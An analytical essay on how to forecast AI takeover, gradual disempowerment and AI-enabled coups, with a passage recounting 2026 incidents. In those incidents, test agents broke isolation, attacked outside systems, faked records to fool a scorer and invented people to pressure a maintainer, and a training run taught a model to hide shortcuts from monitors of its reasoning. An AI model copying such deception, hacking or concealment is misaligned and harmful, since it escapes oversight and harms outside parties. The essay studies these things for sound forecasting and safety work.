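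The two forecasts are compatible. A steady 10% a year gives 27% over three years, and a coin flip over the same period requires about 21% a year. Christiano told Patel that the risk over the next year would be well above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed, and in Toronto he said that much of the three-year risk lay in the later part. But the coin flip forecast is conditional, so nobody will be able to score it if governments or companies slow AI down, and people may disagree about whether a slowdown was large enough to matter.

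If development does continue at full speed, the forecast probability is high enough to test. An observer who initially trusts Christiano's 50% and a sceptic's 1% equally would, after three years without a takeover, give Christiano's figure a 34% chance of being the better one. Someone choosing between a yearly risk of 1% and one of 0.1% would need about 75 years without the event to learn as much.

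Defining the event is harder. Christiano's test for who holds power depends on what would happen if people tried to stop the AI systems. If nobody tries, a system people could switch off may look exactly like one they couldn't. A company that lets AI run its warehouses has handed over thousands of decisions a day, but it can probably take them back.

The question also needs a test of whether people meant to hand power over. Suppose a parliament votes to let an AI manage the national currency, changes its mind five years later and finds that it can't get control back. The parliament meant to hand over control, but not permanently. Traders would need to know in advance whether this case counts.

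### What the million-year definition leaves out

FRI had the same difficulty when it brought sceptical and concerned forecasters together in 2023. The researchers first wanted to define existential catastrophe roughly as the philosopher Toby Ord does, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. That would include an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which people survive but can never escape a terrible state. They interviewed experts and revised drafts but could not find satisfactory resolution criteria for either the dystopia or the lost potential, so they dropped both.

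That left extinction and the million-year collapse described earlier. The collapse had to begin before 2100, and the economy counted as tiny if world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, about 1% of its 2022 level. The concerned advisers FRI consulted thought these two outcomes covered enough of what they feared.

This definition is precise enough that a clairvoyant could apply it easily, but nobody could resolve a prediction that uses it either, because an ordinary judge would have to wait a million years to confirm a collapse. Its main advantage over "dystopia" is that two forecasters who read it will imagine roughly the same thing.

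Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that it covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI takeover. He saw no reason for the economy to collapse in a typical takeover. He expected it to grow enormously, and expected whoever held power to keep some humans alive. AIs might kill billions of people while seizing control, then leave the survivors a billionth of the world's resources, which could still support a very large population. They might gain control of an AI company, ally with a powerful country and gather influence without having a reason for mass killing. Or they might negotiate legal rights and come to own nearly everything through their work. Greenblatt accepted that people could disagree about how bad the last two would be, but he counted all three as catastrophes because humanity would lose control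 of its future.

To check its definition, FRI had also asked for the chance that more than 60% of humans would die within a five-year period before 2100. The median concerned participant said 32% and the median sceptic said 1%, compared with 20% and 0.12% for the main definition. This suggests that many in the concerned group expected a takeover to be deadlier than Greenblatt did. But a question about deaths doesn't measure how likely they considered a takeover that killed few people.

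Greenblatt suggested fixing the definition by asking whether the AIs in control could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. One of the FRI researchers called this a helpful direction and agreed that the essential thing to define was AI control of resources and power. Greenblatt then added the condition that either nobody intended these AIs to be humanity's successors, or the people who chose them would later think it would have been much better to choose AIs with better values or to keep control. He thought it unfortunate that the definition had to be so complicated.

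The revised definition includes the takeovers that FRI's definition missed, and it doesn't require waiting a million years. The main difficulty now is deciding what counts as "in control". An AI that runs a city's water supply might be able to poison everyone who drinks from it, even though its operators could still quickly switch it off. The regret condition has a different weakness, because AIs with that much power might also be able to persuade the people who appointed them that everything had gone well.

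It is also hard to find anyone who could resolve the question. After a harsh AI takeover, the members of a judging panel might be dead, afraid or deceived, so they could announce only a fairly lenient one. If someone gives takeover a 30% chance but thinks that only a fifth of takeovers would lead to an honest yes, their best forecast is a 6% chance that the question resolves yes. Readers would then mistake the 6% for that person's estimate of the chance of takeover.

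A question about a failed attempt to stop an AI could come closer to Christiano's test. For example, will a government or developer publicly order the shutdown of an AI system by November 2029 and find copies still running without any person's help 30 days later? People could answer that while they were still in charge, and a yes would be a small case of what Christiano fears. A no would be less informative, since it could mean only that nobody had given such an order.

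### Forecasts of smaller escapes

Forecasters have also written questions about much smaller losses of control. Metaculus forecasters gave a 5% chance to a report of unauthorized access by an AI before 2025. The question opened on 9 December 2024, so it covered only about three weeks, and it resolved no. An event with a 5% chance in every such period has a better than even chance of happening within a year. Metaculus forecasters also gave a 95% chance of unauthorized access by an AI before 2033, which is only about 31% a year if spread evenly over eight years. The 5% forecast therefore implied a higher annual risk, though the 29 people behind it may simply have been reluctant to enter a smaller number.

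Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025) was about access to systems outside the AI's "designated environment". In July 2025, 14 forecasters gave a median date of 10 July 2028 and a one-in-four chance that it would happen before 30 January 2027.

On 11 July 2026, OpenAI's agents got deep into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If the question's title is read plainly, this resolves the question two years before the median forecast. Like the tests in mathematics, it is a case where AI moved faster than most forecasters expected. It doesn't prove that they forecast badly, since a quarter of events should happen before the lower quartile even when forecasts are well judged.

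### The incidents of 2026

Greenblatt and two METR staff members spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that it grew out of a hacking test. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and told each to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a program by exploiting one particular flaw. The test designers estimated that 30–40% of the target programs couldn't be exploited that way.

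About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a way to communicate, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, most of them to learn more about an automated scorer that they believed would read their records and disqualify them for cheating. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks. OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that read the records, so they could have submitted those answers and received full marks.

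The agents' written reasoning shows that many knew the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher because it amounted to manipulating a real person. Automated searches found three to six agents that considered telling a human what was happening, but none did. About 7% of the records contained commands that agents had faked. The fakes that the investigators found were small, obvious experiments meant to fool the scorer rather than people.

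These findings have limits. OpenAI chose the period to be investigated, agreed on the seven questions the investigators would answer, and could remove confidential material, though the investigators wrote that they had disclosed any removals important to their conclusions. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught it making errors and taking the agents' side too readily, and could not rule out that it had lied to them. They also agreed not to assess how far the security breach went, so their report can't settle the Metaculus question about whether the agents took OpenAI's model weights.

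After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic looked for similar incidents in 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three in which the models had broken into other organisations' systems. The tests' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error left the models with access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed.

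Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as severe. It also changed its explanation. It had first called the incidents closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. But when researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run and made it clearer that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that it should not have relied so much on what Claude said it believed.

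The third case came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge across seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total against real people and organisations. An agent running Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

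Christiano used this case in Toronto. In Field's account (*'Sock puppets'*, 2026), the agent created a second agent to pose as a user and hacked the maintainer's email. Neither detail appears in AISI's published summary, so a resolver who relied on press reports could easily rate the incident as more serious than a resolver who relied on the summary would.

| | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's four incidents | AISI's test |
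|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Not intended | Open by mistake | Allowed |
| Agents working together | Hundreds | None | Some reused accounts and instructions that another had left |
| Concealment | Faked records to fool a scorer | None found | Disguised earlier activity when challenged |
| How people found out | Hugging Face detected an intruder | Searches of old records | A security alert |

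Only the first column clearly fits the Metaculus question about leaving a designated environment. AISI included the internet in its agents' environment and says explicitly that nothing escaped. A resolver could argue either way about Anthropic's incidents, because the instructions ruled out internet access but the set-up provided it. The AISI case fits the question worst, yet it involved the most deliberate deception of a real person.

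Counting incidents wouldn't solve this. In Anthropic's first review, six of 141,006 runs went wrong, or about one in 23,500. In AISI's test, nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 did, or about one in five. Most of that gap must come from the conditions, since AISI used a single hard challenge with open internet access, while Anthropic counted every run in which a model might have got online. The number of known incidents also depends on how hard people look. Anyone forecasting in June 2026 how many incidents Anthropic would report that summer would mostly have been predicting whether Anthropic would search for them.

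### Feared behaviour or too much effort

The modest reading of these events is that the agents took their assigned tasks too far. OpenAI's agents were working toward passing scores, and Anthropic found no sign that Claude had any goal beyond the exercise. AISI described the deception in its test as a by-product of trying to finish. Testers had also switched off filters that normally block hacking, and had sometimes set tasks that were impossible or seemed to be, so it is not surprising that the agents looked for a way around the limits.

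Those who see the feared behaviour reply that the threat model only requires an AI to pursue some goal so persistently that it gathers resources, deceives people and evades controls along the way. The AI doesn't have to hate people or want power. Christiano explains the danger by saying that training rewards models for high scores rather than for really helping. On this view, an agent that attacks an outside company only to get a better test score is a fairly direct example of the problem, so its motive doesn't excuse the behaviour.

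The readings lead to different predictions. If the agents were just overdoing their tasks, they should behave much better when the tasks are solvable and the limits are clear, and stop when the task is over. If something closer to the feared behaviour is developing, they should keep resources for later, work for purposes outside any task, and hide from people as well as scorers.

The evidence so far mostly favours the modest reading, with some exceptions. OpenAI told the agents to use only the intended flaw, and they spent days getting around that. In AISI's test, some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. The strongest evidence against the modest reading is that some of OpenAI's agents knowingly risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. An agent pursuing only its own score wouldn't do that. OpenAI had trained agents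 to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain it, but Wijk and colleagues had no remit to investigate.

Compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt to Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, more than 50% of the way to a full AI takeover. Nobody can resolve that claim, because nobody knows how to measure the distance to a takeover. But she also expected that within about six months, leading agents would probably be capable of running their own hidden operation inside an AI company. That prediction can be checked around the end of February 2027. A resolver would have to rely on a staged test or an attempt that people caught, since a successful operation would go unnoticed.

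### Warning levels

A yes-or-no question allows only two answers for these events, whereas IST uses graded warning levels, from Level 0 (normal operation) to Level 5 (the mechanisms for controlling AI are fundamentally compromised). It starts from a list of indicators, which are behaviours that would be worrying if observed, such as deception or taking resources without permission. Documented cases of these behaviours are called "indications". Incidents reach Level 2 when they move from test environments into real operating systems and several indications point to the same indicator.

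By that standard, IST rated the incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI at Level 2, because in all of them agents reached real systems and took resources without permission. The rating depends on what "moving out of the test environment" means. The agents attacked real systems, but they were all taking tests at the time, so a stricter rater could reasonably have rated the incidents lower. IST accepts that the agents seemed focused on finishing their tasks and not on any broader goal, so its rating doesn't assume they had one.

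Levels also give forecasters more predictions to be scored on. In an invented example, a calm forecaster gives chances of 30%, 10% and 3% that events will reach at least Levels 3, 4 and 5 by the end of 2027, and a worried one gives 60%, 30% and 10%. One way to score them is to add up the squared differences between forecast and outcome at the three thresholds, counting the outcome as 1 if events reach that level and 0 if they don't. Lower scores are better.

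| Highest level reached | Calm forecaster | Worried forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Level 3 | 0.50 | 0.26 |

Either result clearly separates the two. A single question about Level 5 would resolve no in both cases and give them nearly equal scores of 0.0009 and 0.01.

The levels work this way only if the danger increases through them in order. If an AI waited to act until it was sure of winning, a long period at Level 2 would be falsely reassuring. The scale also needs an independent judge, because IST both wrote and applied it. Having panel members rate several past incidents without seeing each other's answers would show how much the ratings depend on the rater.

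### The hiding problem

Every early sign discussed so far depends on somebody noticing it. A schemer is an AI that pretends to share its developers' aims while working towards its own. A more capable schemer recognises more of the tests and behaves well in them, so it is caught less often than a clumsy one. Test results might therefore get worse when AI first becomes able to scheme, then improve as it becomes better at scheming. As with the sabotage tests discussed earlier, a clean result would do little to reassure someone who expects a dangerous AI to hide.

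When researchers recreated the Mythos 5 incident in Anthropic's follow-up tests, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The drop could be a real improvement, or the newer models could be better at recognising a test. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world. Anthropic also has separate evidence of improvement, because adding more alignment exercises to training reduced the self-serving reasoning on a test that the researchers had kept out of the training.

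A measure of bad behaviour can improve while the behaviour gets worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives a small but clear example from a training run that was not part of any released model. In that run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Words related to such shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the answers rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

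If the signs in the answers track the number of shortcuts, the figures can be combined for a model that took 100 shortcuts at the start.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

The model took a quarter more shortcuts, and the number it didn't mention quadrupled. Yet someone who counted only the admitted shortcuts would have reported a 10% improvement, and someone who searched for suspicious words would have reported 61%. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

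The model left certain things out because training rewarded it for doing so, which doesn't show that it was scheming. A developer who wanted safe-looking records could produce the same effect without meaning to, ending up with a worse model that gets better test results. A forecasting question about how often models admit to cheating would reward training that teaches models to hide it.

A test can also come back clean simply because nobody thought to test for the problem. Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of the 2026 incidents because nobody had tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained signs both that it was real and that it was simulated. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling its written reasoning, which nobody knew when the model came out because the test for it didn't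 exist yet. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that the newer Argon model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it. This result is encouraging, but it is mainly evidence about how the model responds to the temptations that testers thought to include.

Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that the agents of 2026 reasoned about how to avoid detection by people. The agents mostly did not tamper with their written reasoning, even while they were faking other parts of their records, so investigators could learn their motives largely by reading it. This approach may not keep working. One of the monitoring systems that Anthropic tested would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it read the model's reasoning, which led it to treat the environment as simulated. Mythos 5 was also more likely to admit that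 it might have done harm when researchers said that no outside observer would see the answer.

Forecasters can write questions about how reliable the tests are. One is whether, within a year of releasing its next leading model, a developer will find an incident more serious than anything in its pre-release report. Another is what share of its shortcuts the model leaves out of its written reasoning. Google has shown how to estimate this share, because shortcuts leave traces in the answers that people can check without relying on the model's reasoning. The same method cannot detect a plan that an AI has not yet acted on, because the plan leaves no such traces.

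## Gradual loss of human influence and concentration of power

People could also lose control of the future without any AI planning it. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how this could happen in two parts. In the first, machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure, which is not always what they want. Reducing reported crime, for example, is easier than reducing actual crime. As AI pursues such targets more effectively, society could drift away from what anyone wanted, in what Christiano called a "slow-rolling catastrophe". In the second, training also produces systems that try to expand their own influence, which eventually leads to sudden breakdowns.

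*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and government even if AI improves only in small steps and no AI tries to seize power. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes another slow route to catastrophe, in which lesser harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption weaken society until a shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. That collapse would have a date, although a resolver would probably blame the final shock rather than the years of damage before it. The decline described in *Gradual Disempowerment* might never include such an event.

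Power might also become concentrated in a small group. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* describes leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to use AI to stage a coup, even in established democracies.

### Why institutions need people

Institutions serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter even more that governments and companies can't function without people. About 60% of American GDP goes to workers, who spend much of it on what companies sell. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrow the government. According to 80,000 Hours' *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, democracy first flourished when industrial countries needed educated, informed citizens to stay competitive.

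AI could weaken all of these ties. A company staffed by AI doesn't have to worry about strikes, a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to please its citizens, and automated police won't refuse to break up a protest. Remedies can also backfire. If the government pays everyone an income from AI profits, people depend more on a state that needs them less.

The closest existing comparison is with states that depend on oil revenue, which are often less accountable to their citizens. Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, but it is only a partial counterexample because it was a democracy before it found the oil and still needs its citizens' work and taxes. Its case does suggest that established institutions can survive when a state becomes somewhat less dependent on the public.

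Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe only the feedback that makes matters worse. In their scenarios, society moves towards disaster with little resistance, whereas real societies argue, organise and sometimes reverse course. This is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss resistance but expect it to weaken as people lose economic and political leverage. The disagreement is useful to forecasters because it concerns observable events. Serious conflicts over AI should change how countries use it if Jedlička is right, but if Kulveit and colleagues are right, countries that restrict AI should come under growing pressure from competitors to drop the restrictions.

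### Looking for an event

Even someone who accepts the mechanism needs an event to forecast. Suppose a government hands AI 5% of the decisions people still make each year. People would be making half of all decisions after about 14 years and a tenth after about 45. No distinct event marks either point, so the date when people lose control depends on the threshold the question's writer chooses. Different thresholds may explain some of the gap between the forecasts of 2045 and 2450 for when AI will displace humans as the main force determining the future.

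Some definitions of catastrophe exclude a slow decline. Kasirzadeh quotes Toby Ord, who applies the word only to a single decisive event, not to a series of events that are bad only when added together. A resolver using that definition would have to answer no when asked whether such a series was a catastrophe, however much harm it did in total.

The cause is also hard to identify. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points out that no single agent brings about a gradual loss of control. If 10,000 companies each replace a few workers, removing any one company changes almost nothing, so none of them counts as a cause under the but-for test.

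People may also welcome each step that reduces their influence. Kulveit and colleagues imagine a state in which AI has reduced crime and petty corruption and improved public services, while citizens have less and less say in how the state runs. In that case, questions about whether the public will protest or living standards will fall would both resolve no.

The harm here depends on what people would have chosen. Citizens who let AI run the tax office have arguably lost nothing if they understood the consequences and still preferred it, but they may have lost a great deal if they drifted into the arrangement. A resolver would see the same tax office in both cases, and could tell them apart only by knowing what people would have decided with better information and a real alternative.

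The evidence could also become unreliable. If AI writes the news, compiles the statistics and advises the people who interpret them, people may sincerely report that all is well after they have lost control. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Christiano suggested that developers could train AI to produce outcomes that look acceptable to people on video, and that the videos might still look fine after things had gone badly wrong. The researcher Carl Shulman asked why an AI trained that way wouldn't tamper with the cameras. Christiano expected people to prevent such crude tampering, at least for a long while, which would leave problems too complicated for anyone to see on video.

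The decline might be faster than "gradual" suggests. Christiano thought AI systems might openly take over only about a year after things went wrong. Shulman thought the middle stage was unstable, because people who still had fairly trustworthy AI would use it to repair the damage, and people who could no longer repair it would soon lose everything else. If either is right, an annual statistic might record the decline only once or twice before it was too late.

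### Labour's share of income

Because there is no single event to forecast, forecasters need a proxy. Kulveit and colleagues suggest several, but admit that there is often no outside reference point for checking them. The most obvious is labour's share of income, which measures how much of the economy's income pays for human work. By their account, the American share has stayed near 60% for over a century, so a fall to 40% would be remarkable.

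A fall in labour's share of income wouldn't necessarily be harmful. If the economy doubled while labour's share fell from 60% to 40%, total pay would still rise by a third. People could also live on shares or a public income. Pensioners earn very little from work, yet politicians court them. But pensioners live in countries that still depend on other people's work, so their example doesn't show what would happen if nobody's work mattered.

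People could also lose influence while labour's share of income held up. Kulveit and colleagues propose, among other remedies, taxing AI and subsidising human participation in important industries. That would support labour's share even if the subsidised workers only approved decisions they didn't understand. In their simplified model, wages rise early in automation and then collapse before it is complete, so ten years of rising wages would be compatible with the worry.

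A question about labour's share can still test one step in the mechanism. If AI became able to do most jobs and the share stayed near 60% for many years without subsidies, that would be strong evidence against the theory. The other measures that Kulveit and colleagues suggest have similar gaps.

| Proxy | How it could rise without the harm | How the harm could come without it |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP | People own the AI and direct what it does | AI produces little itself but decides how people spend and invest |
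| Share of major company decisions made mainly by AI | Owners set the aims and can easily reverse the decisions | Executives sign whatever the AI recommends |
| Share of popular culture made by AI | People choose it and can easily find alternatives | People make the films, but to suit the AI that recommends them |
| Complexity of laws | Legislators add detail, as they did long before AI | AI drafts short, clear laws that nobody in parliament wanted |

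### Democracy scores

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU) would class as authoritarian by 2040. Two of them, China and Russia, are classed that way now. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives about a 25% chance that two of the other eight (the US, Germany, Japan, the UK, India, France, Italy and Canada) will have joined them, and a 5% chance that the total will reach five or more.

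These forecasts are alarming, but they don't show how much of the risk comes from AI. When forecasters assume nothing about AI progress, their median forecast is that the total will stay at roughly two. Someone could expect that total and still give a 20% chance of four or more. Rapid AI progress would then add only five percentage points.

The score could fall for reasons unrelated to AI. The EIU's global average began to decline well before ChatGPT existed. It worsened for eight years in a row before improving slightly in 2025, according to Democracy Without Borders, a campaign group.

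A country could also become much less democratic without counting toward the forecast. The EIU scores countries' democracy out of 10, and The Common Sense's *Global Democracy Slide Pauses in 2025* (2026) puts the cut-off for an authoritarian regime at 4. Food Logistics' *U.S. Democracy Deteriorates Following President Trump’s Inauguration* reports that the American score fell from 7.85 to 7.65 in 2025. If it kept falling by 0.2 a year, it would reach about 4.65 in 2040 and cross the cut-off around 2044, so fifteen more years of decline would not affect the forecast.

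The choice of index also matters. V-Dem, a research project that also rates democracies, already classes India as an autocracy, according to Democracy Without Borders. A question based on V-Dem's ratings would therefore start from three. V-Dem finds that 74% of the world's people live in autocracies, while the EIU puts 39.2% under authoritarian regimes, partly because the EIU has a separate category for hybrid regimes. They also disagree about the trend. The EIU found a slight improvement in 2025, but Kaire (2026) cites V-Dem's finding that 41% of people live in countries that are becoming more authoritarian.

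The larger problem for gradual disempowerment is that an index can record free elections, a lively press and high turnout in a country where elected officials no longer decide much. The EIU also scores how well government functions, which might catch some of this, but a government that AI runs efficiently could score very well. The index is much better suited to the fear that an elected leader will use AI for surveillance and repression, since it was built to detect censorship and rigged elections.

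### Decisions handed to chatbots

A third kind of proxy comes from observing individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They defined a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. Two of the four researchers had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, and two worked for Anthropic, so the company was helping to study its own product.

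Since a transcript seldom shows what someone values, the study mostly measured the potential for harm. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, as when Claude agreed with a user that strangers were conspiring against them. This appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Signs that users had adopted or acted on false beliefs appeared in 0.048%, and signs that they had acted against their values appeared in 0.018%. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because people who regret following advice don't always go back to tell the chatbot.

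Claude also did the rating, and its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. But the scale had only four levels, so Claude could have rated many cases severe that a person would have rated moderate, or the reverse. Such errors could greatly change the total for something that occurs only once in 1,300 conversations.

In conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. Claude may have changed, different people may have begun sending ratings, or users may have come to trust Claude with more personal matters. Users also rated these conversations more favorably than average, which is evidence for one part of the worry, that people can like exchanges that weaken their judgment. A company that tracks customer satisfaction could therefore mistake an increase in such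 conversations for an improvement in its product.

Handing over a decision is not harmful in itself. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone who uses GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars has lost a skill but not control of their life. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that in about 6% of a million sampled conversations, people sought advice on what to do next. A doubling of that share could mean that people were losing confidence in their own judgment, or that people who could never afford a good adviser now had one.

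The opposite error, missing a real loss of power, is more serious. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations and had some of the lowest rates of moderate or severe potential, below 1%. Yet AI has taken over a great deal of programming work. A programmer could get honest, accurate help from a chatbot every day until the employer no longer needed programmers. None of those conversations would count as a problem in the study, and correctly so, because it measures what happens to a person within a situation, not how much power the situation leaves them.

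### An expert survey with a broad definition

Researchers can ask experts about harm of every kind instead of choosing one proxy. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study led from MIT and the University of Queensland. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds, seeing each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the following five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

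The catastrophic level included more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in financial losses, but also "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in" and a worldwide loss of privacy. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level if organisations and governments took no new precautions. They gave the concentration of power and wealth through AI an 18% chance, falling to 11% with practical, cost-effective precautions.

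This breadth is useful because a survey that counts only deaths gives a peaceful, permanent dictatorship a score of zero, however bad its subjects find it. The MIT study let experts register their fear of such a dictatorship and compare it with their fear of weapons.

The 18% doesn't refer to any one event. One expert may have been thinking of a $100 billion loss and another of worldwide tyranny. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that lock-in might belong at the same level as 100 million deaths rather than one million, and that people may find gradual social changes harder to picture than attacks. A $50 billion loss falls in a gap between the scale's top two levels, and an authoritarian takeover that isn't global counts only as "severe". Saeri and colleagues also note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of about 800 million deaths produced probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.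 Most of the difference from 18% could come from the definition, though they warn that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be unusually worried.

The estimates for the 18 risks don't combine into a single forecast of catastrophe. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If they all described the same few disasters, it could be as low as the largest single estimate, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues expect the outcomes to be correlated, but they didn't ask for the combined probability.

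Experts may also blame AI for dangers it is only loosely connected to, including disasters that would have happened anyway. The study compared futures with and without new precautions, but both included AI, so its results can't show how likely a collapse of democracy would be if AI stopped improving.

LEAP's survey on catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity offers a partial check on whether experts are just relabelling old dangers as AI risks, because it covered all causes as well as AI. With rapid progress, the median expert put the risk by 2100 at 15% from any cause and 10% from AI. With slow progress, the median expert put the AI risk at 2% and attributed roughly 30% of the total risk to AI, which implies a total of about 7%. Moving from slow to rapid progress therefore adds about eight points to both the AI risk and the total, whereas relabelling alone would have left the total unchanged.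 Combining medians like this is rough, and the MIT panel was a different group answering about different harms, but both questions would be easy to add to a future version of the MIT survey.

### Coups and permanent rule

A sudden coup is much easier to forecast than a slow decline in human influence, because it has a date and people usually know within days who controls the capital. Forethought identifies three features of advanced AI that would make a coup easier to carry out: AI workers could be completely loyal to one leader, they could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a few people could have sole access to the most powerful systems.

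In an interview with Wiblin (2025), Forethought's Tom Davidson described three routes to power. Plotters could turn an automated army against the government, a private group could build its own armed forces, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on their power. Predictions about the first two would resolve fairly well. The third could take years and remain technically legal, so predictions about it would have most of the same problems as democracy scores.

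Even for a sudden seizure of power, the usual definition of a coup is too narrow. Political scientists who keep lists of coups generally define one as an illegal attempt to remove the sitting leader, and often count it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. That excludes a president who uses AI to stay in office illegally, although heads of state are among the people Forethought worries about most. A better question would cover anyone who takes or keeps control of a national government in violation of its constitution. It would also require evidence that AI did work for which the plotters would otherwise have needed soldiers or officials. That evidence could stay hidden if the AI is secretly loyal to the plotters, so forecasters could separately ask whether an audit will find a model in government use that someone has trained to serve plotters covertly.

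The sudden half of Christiano's story also includes an event of this kind. In the comments, he stood by the claim that military leaders might issue an order and find it ignored. That would be fairly easy to recognise if the leaders admitted it.

Lock-in is the hardest of these worries to check because it is a claim about all future time. Suppose one person believes that a new AI-backed dictatorship will last forever, and another thinks it has a 1% chance of falling each year. The second person gives it a 60.5% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of surviving for 50 years. Its survival would therefore favour permanence by a factor of only about 1.65, and that evidence would arrive only after people had lived under the dictatorship for 50 years.

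People might also lock in their values for reasons that seem good. Wei Dai, another commenter on Christiano's essay, suggested that someone might fix an AI's values early to protect those values from manipulation, then discover too late that they were wrong. Observers could date the decision, but nobody could tell at the time whether it was permanent or mistaken.

A failed attempt to undo a change is the nearest thing to a test of whether people have lost influence. Christiano told AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety, that people would eventually be unable to roll back the changes because the AI systems doing most of the world's work wouldn't want them to. A forecaster could ask whether a legislature will vote to remove AI from a public service and the AI will still be running that service two years later. But governments also miss deadlines for ordinary reasons such as cost, and people who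 are happy with an arrangement won't try to reverse it.

### Should a worry this vague guide policy?

Sceptics argue that a worry should not guide policy if it cannot be checked. If no observation could show that human influence is declining, none could show that a policy has protected it, so the policy would never have to end. The same kind of worry could be raised about almost any technology. Limiting AI's influence will also often mean giving up some of its benefits, as Kulveit and colleagues accept. Sceptics can add that AI is already widely used, so people who hold this worry should say how capable it must become before the damage is noticeable.

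Defenders reply that people often recognise slow changes only afterwards. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting from a very strong position. No single day marked the change, and the phrase "industrial revolution" became common in English only in the 1880s, about a century after it began. An aristocrat in 1790 who accepted only predictions with a fixed date and someone to judge the outcome would have learned nothing useful about this coming loss of power.

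This is a good argument against ignoring slow changes, but hindsight makes it look stronger than it is, because people forget the many predicted declines that never happened. Most people in England also benefited when landowners lost power, so it isn't always a catastrophe when those with influence lose it. And anyone could have followed much of that change as it happened by counting the landowners in parliament or comparing rents with factory profits.

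Sceptics can therefore reasonably require each policy to have a purpose that people can check, but not a single question that captures the whole worry. A ban on AI in government would need much better evidence than any of these proxies provides. A rule that officials must be able to overrule the AI would be far less burdensome, and it can be tested. An office that uses AI to decide benefit claims could insert deliberate mistakes into the AI's recommendations, as airports send fake weapons through their scanners, and publish the share that staff catch. If staff caught 90% of the mistakes one year and 30% a few years later, people would have lost some control over that office, even if claimants were more satisfied than before.

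## Putting probabilities on claims that cannot be checked

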